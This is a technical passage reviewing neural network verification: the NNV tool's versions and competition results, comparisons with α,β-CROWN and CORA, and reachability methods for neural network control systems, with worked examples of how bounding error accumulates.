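NNV 1.0, released in 2020, collected these algorithms in one MATLAB program. It handled feedforward networks, convolutional networks and control systems, and offered polytopes, star sets and zonotopes. NNV 2.0 (2023) added recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network defines a rate of change. It also added a faster but looser star method and support for the standard file formats. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) presented a third version, which covers video, networks that operate on graphs, errors in a network's weights, and fairness (for example, whether changing only a person's sex would change a decision).

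The author lists suggest how to divide the credit. Xiang was first author of the three papers of 2017 and 2018 on single networks, written with Tran and Johnson. Tran was first author of the star-set paper (Xiang was sixth of seven authors), the ImageStar paper (third of four) and the NNV 1.0 paper (sixth of eight). Xiang, by then at Augusta, was also a co-author of *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*, in which Tran, Pal and colleagues extended the star-set work.

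Manzanas Lopez, Choi, Tran and Johnson wrote the NNV 2.0 paper without Xiang, who is not among NNV3's eleven authors either. Johnson is an author of all of these papers. Author order is an imperfect guide to who did what, but it supports calling Xiang a co-author of NNV 1.0 and a leader of the work before it, though not the inventor of star-set verification.

### What NNV3 can prove

NNV3 can account for errors in a network's weights, such as those from rounding them to save memory. For a fixed input, the values entering a layer are known, so the layer's output is linear in its weights. The errors can therefore serve as coefficients of a star set, which gives the exact reachable set of that layer. Later ReLU layers need the approximate method.

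Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. They let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2 percent of the layer's weight range, roughly the error from rounding to eight bits. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, while a rival method proved 13. The images left unproved may still keep their correct label. Perturbing wider layers or several layers at once adds many coefficients, which slows the linear programs in the later layers.

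Their ACAS Xu results still show an older problem. Of 20 queries for one property, the exact method settled 11 and exceeded the 900-second limit on the other nine. The approximate method settled 13, in less than a second each on average, and left seven undecided.

For networks too large for either method, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network on sampled inputs. It then uses 9,230 further samples to estimate how far the simpler model's outputs can be from the network's, and enlarges the simpler model's output set by that margin. Tumlin and colleagues used this mode on TinyYOLO, a small object detector, and got a positive result for three properties in about two minutes each.

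The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9 percent confidence over the random choice of samples, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 percent chance of producing an output inside the computed set. This is weaker than a proof, because the set may miss the outputs of up to one input in a thousand.

The three-ReLU spike from the discussion of testing illustrates the danger. Its output is 0 except within a ten-millionth of one point, where it rises to 1. If 9,230 samples are drawn evenly from [−1, 1], the chance that any of them lands in the spike is about one in a thousand, so the mode would almost certainly accept the claim that the output never exceeds 0.5. The probabilistic guarantee would hold, since nearly all inputs give 0, but the claim would be false. An attacker would search for the bad input rather than sample at random, so the guarantee is better suited to inputs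 that arise by chance, provided that the samples resemble them.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every team cloud computers of equal cost. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid violating input, earns nothing for "unknown" or a time-out, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Speed does not matter within the time limit. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 there, and the others score in proportion. The main track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

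| Place (of 13) | Tool | Score | Proofs | Violations found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
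| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

NNV scored about half as many points as the winner. It solved every query on two benchmarks, one predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts and the other approximating network controllers. It also solved 177 of 186 ACAS Xu queries, while the top three tools solved all 186. On a benchmark of medium-sized image classifiers, it produced 93 proofs, slightly more than PyRAT.

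On other benchmarks, NNV often found violations but could not prove safety. On the 100 logic formulas encoded as networks, it found all 50 violations but none of the 50 proofs. On the image classifiers trained to be provably robust, it solved three of 60 queries, all by finding violations. It solved nothing on five benchmarks, including VGG16, although ImageStar had become known for its results on that network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 queries.

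NNV gave no wrong answers, and neither did n2v. But its entry includes the probabilistic mode, and the published scores do not separate probabilistic verdicts from proofs. A tool loses points for a false "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a valid violation.

NNV's relative position has hardly changed since 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that NNV also came fifth that year, out of seven tools. It scored 796.4 points, again about half the leading score, which was α,β-CROWN's 1566.9. NNV has since overtaken CORA, but a new entrant, Vibecheck, ranked above both.

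The organizers of the 2025 competition also tried a second scoring method, which accepted violations that were off by a tiny rounding error. Under that method, NNV had 19 wrong answers and dropped to sixth. The 2026 rules no longer penalize a "safe" verdict because of such borderline violations, so the fact that NNV had no wrong answers in 2026 is not clear evidence that it improved.

### Why star methods trail the leader

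Much of the gap comes from the amount of computation each bound takes. α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once using matrix arithmetic on a graphics processor. NNV's star methods solve linear programs on an ordinary processor, and only NNV's probabilistic mode uses a graphics processor. A linear program can give a tighter bound than a single pass of CROWN, but α,β-CROWN recovers much of the difference with less computation by tuning its slopes.

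The tools also differ in how they split neurons. NNV first searches for a violation by simulation, then tries a loose star set, a tighter one and finally exact analysis where possible. The loose and tighter star methods split no neurons, while exact analysis splits every neuron that is unstable within a piece. Branch and bound falls between splitting none and splitting all of these neurons.

Star sets can do better than NNV's score suggests. The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, combines them with cheaper approximations and proved all 139 ACAS Xu queries that hold, while NNV proved 130. nnenum came eleventh partly because it gave 54 wrong answers on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. Vibecheck, also from Stony Brook, uses star sets among several methods and adds branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding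 agent.

The Vanderbilt group is rebuilding NNV in Python as n2v, which needs no MATLAB licence and works directly with PyTorch, the library many researchers use to build their networks. It supports exact and approximate star sets and solves linear programs in batches. In its first competition, n2v found more violations than NNV but far fewer proofs, and it solved only 118 of the ACAS Xu queries.

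A ranking by solved queries reflects little of NNV's breadth. The competition does not require tools to compute the reachable set or the full set of violating inputs, both of which exact star sets provide. It also does not test the step-by-step analysis of a network inside a feedback loop, which NNV has offered since its first release. In a comparison of 16 tools by Tumlin and colleagues, who develop NNV, only NNV handled video and other three-dimensional data, errors in the weights, and time series of varying length. They describe many of their tests as demonstrations of feasibility, not of scale. NNV3 cannot yet handle attention, the mechanism behind large language models, which α,β-CROWN supports.

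## Neural networks that control physical systems

Xiang's methods for single networks also form half of a method for verifying controllers. Xiang and Johnson (2018) explained in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* that such verification was needed because engineers had no effective way to predict everything a neural controller might do, and so could use neural controllers only in systems with "the lowest levels of safety integrity".

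A controller is harder to verify than an image classifier because its outputs affect its later inputs. A steering command changes where the car is, and the new position determines the next command. The verifier therefore has to recompute the controller's input set at every step.

### The closed-loop algorithm

In a neural network control system, a network steers a physical system, called the plant, whose motion follows known differential equations. The network reads measurements of the plant at regular sampling instants and holds its output constant in between. The reachable set now contains every state the plant can get into from a given set of starting states. Xiang and Johnson's algorithm computes an over-approximation of it as follows:

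1. From the set of possible states at a sampling instant, it works out which measurements the controller could receive.
2. It cuts that set of measurements into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the controller's output for each box.
3. It gives the possible states and the possible control values to a reachability tool for differential equations. The tool returns a set containing every state the plant could pass through before the next sampling instant.
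4. It takes the possible states at that instant as the new starting set and repeats the steps until a fixed end time.

If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the end time. Otherwise the algorithm returns "uncertain". (The printed pseudocode mistakenly checks for overlap with the safe region, although the proposition before it states the condition correctly.)

Step 3 relies on tools that other groups had built for plants without neural networks. The new parts were step 2 and the combination of the two analyses. Step 2 accepts smooth activation functions such as tanh, which control engineers often used. Xiang and Johnson believed that nobody had yet verified closed loops with such controllers.

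Their own test was only a demonstration, using a plant with two state variables and a controller with five hidden neurons, both with random coefficients. Over ten time steps, the computed sets did not overlap an unsafe square, and 1,000 random simulations stayed inside those sets.

### Placing the cuts by simulation

Specification-guided bisection, the most efficient of Xiang's methods for single networks, is hard to apply to this loop because it requires an unsafe region for the network's outputs, while a control system's specification usually limits the plant's states.

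In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020), Xiang, Tran and colleagues instead used simulations to decide where to cut. The algorithm runs the controller on a sample of inputs and finds the smallest box containing the outputs. It then computes an output box for the whole input set. If this output box lies inside the simulation box, the algorithm keeps it, because further cuts could not reduce the overall range. Otherwise, it halves the input box and continues as in specification-guided bisection. The simulations affect only where the algorithm cuts, so a poor sample can slow the algorithm but cannot make the result unsound.

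On the robotic arm network from the earlier papers, the new simulation-guided method needed 397 intervals and 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid with the same tolerance needed 16,384 intervals and 4.4 seconds. The claim that the new method needs about 3 percent of the earlier method's computation comes from this one test on a small network with two inputs. Both methods gave the same range for each output, but the simulation-guided method leaves large boxes in the interior, so it can lose details of the reachable set's shape that a fine grid would preserve. Both methods were also computing a tight range, which takes more work than proving that the arm meets its specification. Specification-guided bisection had already proved that with far fewer intervals.

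### The cruise control test

The main closed-loop test involved two cars on a straight road. A small tanh network controlled the rear car, updating its acceleration every 0.2 seconds. The network's inputs were the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car in front.

At the start, both cars travel at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, 83 to 86 metres apart. The front car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. The specification requires the distance between the cars to stay above a limit of 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. This limit is about 52 metres at first. Xiang and colleagues used 100,000 simulations to guide the cuts, and used CORA to analyse the cars' motion. The computed distances stayed above the limit for the full five seconds,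 or 25 control steps, which proved that the specification held.

### How the error builds up

Separating the controller from the plant makes the computed set less precise, because step 3 treats the state and the control value as unrelated. Suppose the plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), the controller is u(k) = −0.5x(k), and x(0) lies between −1 and 1. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the true set halves at every step and is about ±0.031 after five steps.

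Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of u(0), [−0.5, 0.5]. But adding this interval to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5], because the sum includes the impossible case in which x is 1 and u is +0.5. The interval grows by half at every step and reaches about ±7.6 after five steps.

| Step | True set | Independent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 |
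| 4 | ±0.063 | ±5.063 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.594 |

The analysis makes a stable system look unstable because it discards the fact that u always pushes x towards zero. A better verifier for the controller alone would not help, since every bound on u is already exact for the controller's input interval.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, called the 2020 method too conservative because a real controller would hardly ever apply both of its extreme outputs at the same state. Their method uses CROWN to bound the control value by linear functions of the measurement, then substitutes these bounds into the plant's equations. In the example, both bounds would be −0.5x, and the method would find the true set. It also handles large plants if they are linear. One analysis of a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables,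 took about 25 seconds.

### Keeping the link between state and control

Star sets preserve the link between the state and the control value by describing both with the same coefficients. In the example, x = α and u = −0.5α, so the next state is 0.5α. A linear plant maps a star set exactly to another star set by transforming its centre and vectors, as the linear part of a layer does. A nonlinear plant can bend the set into a shape that no single star set matches. For nonlinear plants, NNV passes the set to CORA, and the conversion can lose part of the link.

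Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets. A Taylor model expresses each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the example, the state after five steps is x(0)/32, with no remaining error. A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope whose free numbers may also be multiplied together. It can represent the curve (α, α²) exactly, while an ordinary zonotope must enclose the curve in a wider shape. Every approximation of a nonlinear neuron or plant still adds some error, which later steps may enlarge.

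In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured the effect in NNV 2.0. They used both NNV and their own method to compute the set of states from which a rover steered by a ReLU network might hit an obstacle. Their method solves a differential equation on a fixed grid of states, so it does not pass an enlarged shape from step to step. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

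NNV ran in a mode that replaces the reachable set with a box at every step, which discards the link between the state variables. A tighter mode reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but was too slow for longer horizons. The grid method is limited by the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million points, and a quadrotor's twelve would need 10^24.

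### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" that does not rank its entrants, has included neural network control systems since 2019. NNV took part that year, as described in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, and was one of five tools in 2025. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) noted in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that NNV and CORA had become slightly faster on some benchmarks.

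*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four entrants: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV did not take part that year, although researchers from Vanderbilt, including Johnson, helped to write the report. Three of the entrants use more than plain intervals. CORA analyses the loop with polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the plant with linear bounds from CROWN, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

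The 12 benchmarks include a variant of the cruise control problem in which the front car can start anywhere in a 20-metre range, compared with two metres in Xiang's test. CORA proved this variant safe in 3.2 seconds. Across all the benchmarks, CORA proved 14 of its 23 queries, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the proofs, for a pole balanced on a moving cart, covered a starting set shrunk to 40 percent of its intended width in each dimension.

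CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor with twelve state variables reaches its target height and stays there, but it could not settle a spacecraft docking problem with only four. The simulations looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", as in the interval example. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, so the difficulty probably comes from bounding the controller, which has 512 hidden neurons, over a wide starting set for 40 control steps.

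### Verifying a smaller network instead

Xiang later addressed the problem of scale by analysing a smaller network in place of the original controller. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction*, Xiang and Shao (2023) first compute a guaranteed bound ρ on how far the outputs of the original controller and a reduced version can differ. At every control step, the verifier analyses only the reduced controller and enlarges its output set by ρ in each direction. The enlarged set contains every output of the original controller, so a proof of safety using these sets also applies to the original system.

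The bound ρ can come from the same kind of reachability analysis, applied to a combined network that outputs the difference between the two networks' outputs. This requires analyzing the large network, but not at every control step. The bound must hold for every measurement the controller might receive during the run. If the computed states lead to measurements outside the region where ρ is valid, the proof fails.

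Enlarging the set makes the analysis more conservative, but a stable loop can keep this effect small if the analysis preserves the link between state and control. If the reduced controller in the earlier example is −0.5x and ρ is 0.01, each step halves the set and adds 0.01 on either side. After five steps the set is about ±0.051 instead of ±0.031. The added part never exceeds 0.02, however long the loop runs. Xiang and Shao applied the method to the cruise control system and reported a large reduction in computing time.

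Comparing two networks is also useful when engineers replace a learned component in a system already in service. The US National Science Foundation funds a project by Xiang on this problem. *CAREER* (Xiang, 2024), a poster on the project's progress, says the project aims to provide formal safety guarantees throughout a system's life. The work so far includes verified compression of feedforward and convolutional networks and formal tests of whether a compressed network is equivalent to the original. If engineers have proved the old controller safe with some margin, a small enough bound on the difference between the two controllers could extend the proof to the new one. The poster reports no measurements of how often this succeeds.

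### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Another way to address the problem of scale is to change how the controller is trained. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass whole sets of slightly altered inputs through the controller during training, instead of one input at a time. They penalize large output sets, so the controller learns to respond similarly to similar measurements. They found that ordinary adversarial training, which uses individual altered inputs, protects a controller only against the kind of attack that produced those inputs. They could verify set-trained controllers for input errors up to nine times as large as with standard training.

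One ARCH-COMP benchmark compares two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. Both have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the conventionally trained controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. The comparison covers only one pair of controllers, and several of the researchers behind the training method also develop CORA. However, Wendl and colleagues report that the advantage holds with other verifiers. The training method cannot help with a controller that engineers are unable to retrain.

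### What a proof depends on

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, with a particular specification, time span and limit on sensing errors. The cruise control proof, for example, covers only five seconds, and in the model the front car is still travelling at about 20 metres per second when they end. Real cars can brake several times as hard as that car does in the test. The controller also receives perfect measurements of distance and speed.

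Changing an assumption can change whether a tool finds a system safe. One ARCH-COMP benchmark concerns a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The specification covers every acceleration a pilot might choose in response, but tools that cannot handle all of them may assume just one. For one initial rate of climb, CORA proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. In 2025, immrax treated controllers as reacting continuously, while the other tools modelled the delay between samples. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed conflicting results on two benchmarks to this difference.

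Sensing is harder to model. Many machines rely on cameras or laser scanners, whose data pass through further neural networks before reaching the controller, and it is difficult to describe mathematically every image a camera might record. Everett and colleagues argued that analyses like theirs will need realistic models of perception before engineers can adopt them for real safety-critical systems.

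Lin and colleagues avoid modelling the camera by assuming a limit on the error in the estimated position. They argue that this loses no generality, because the limit can always be set high enough to cover every error that occurs in use, though a higher limit makes the result more conservative. For a rover, they calculated how long it could drive in the dark before its growing position error made a collision possible, and used this to decide when to switch on its lights. Random testing, with 10,000 simulations from each grid point, missed many states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to a crash.

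However, nobody knows in advance how large the errors will be in use. Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that taxis along a runway at five metres per second, using a network that estimates its position from camera images. They took the error limits from tests on flight simulator images, and could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68 percent of the test errors. With limits covering 99.7 percent, the same controller was no longer safe, although controllers with other settings were. The guarantee no longer applies once an error exceeds the limits, though such an error need not cause an accident, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. The network could make larger errors on real images taken in fog or low sun than on any of the simulated ones.
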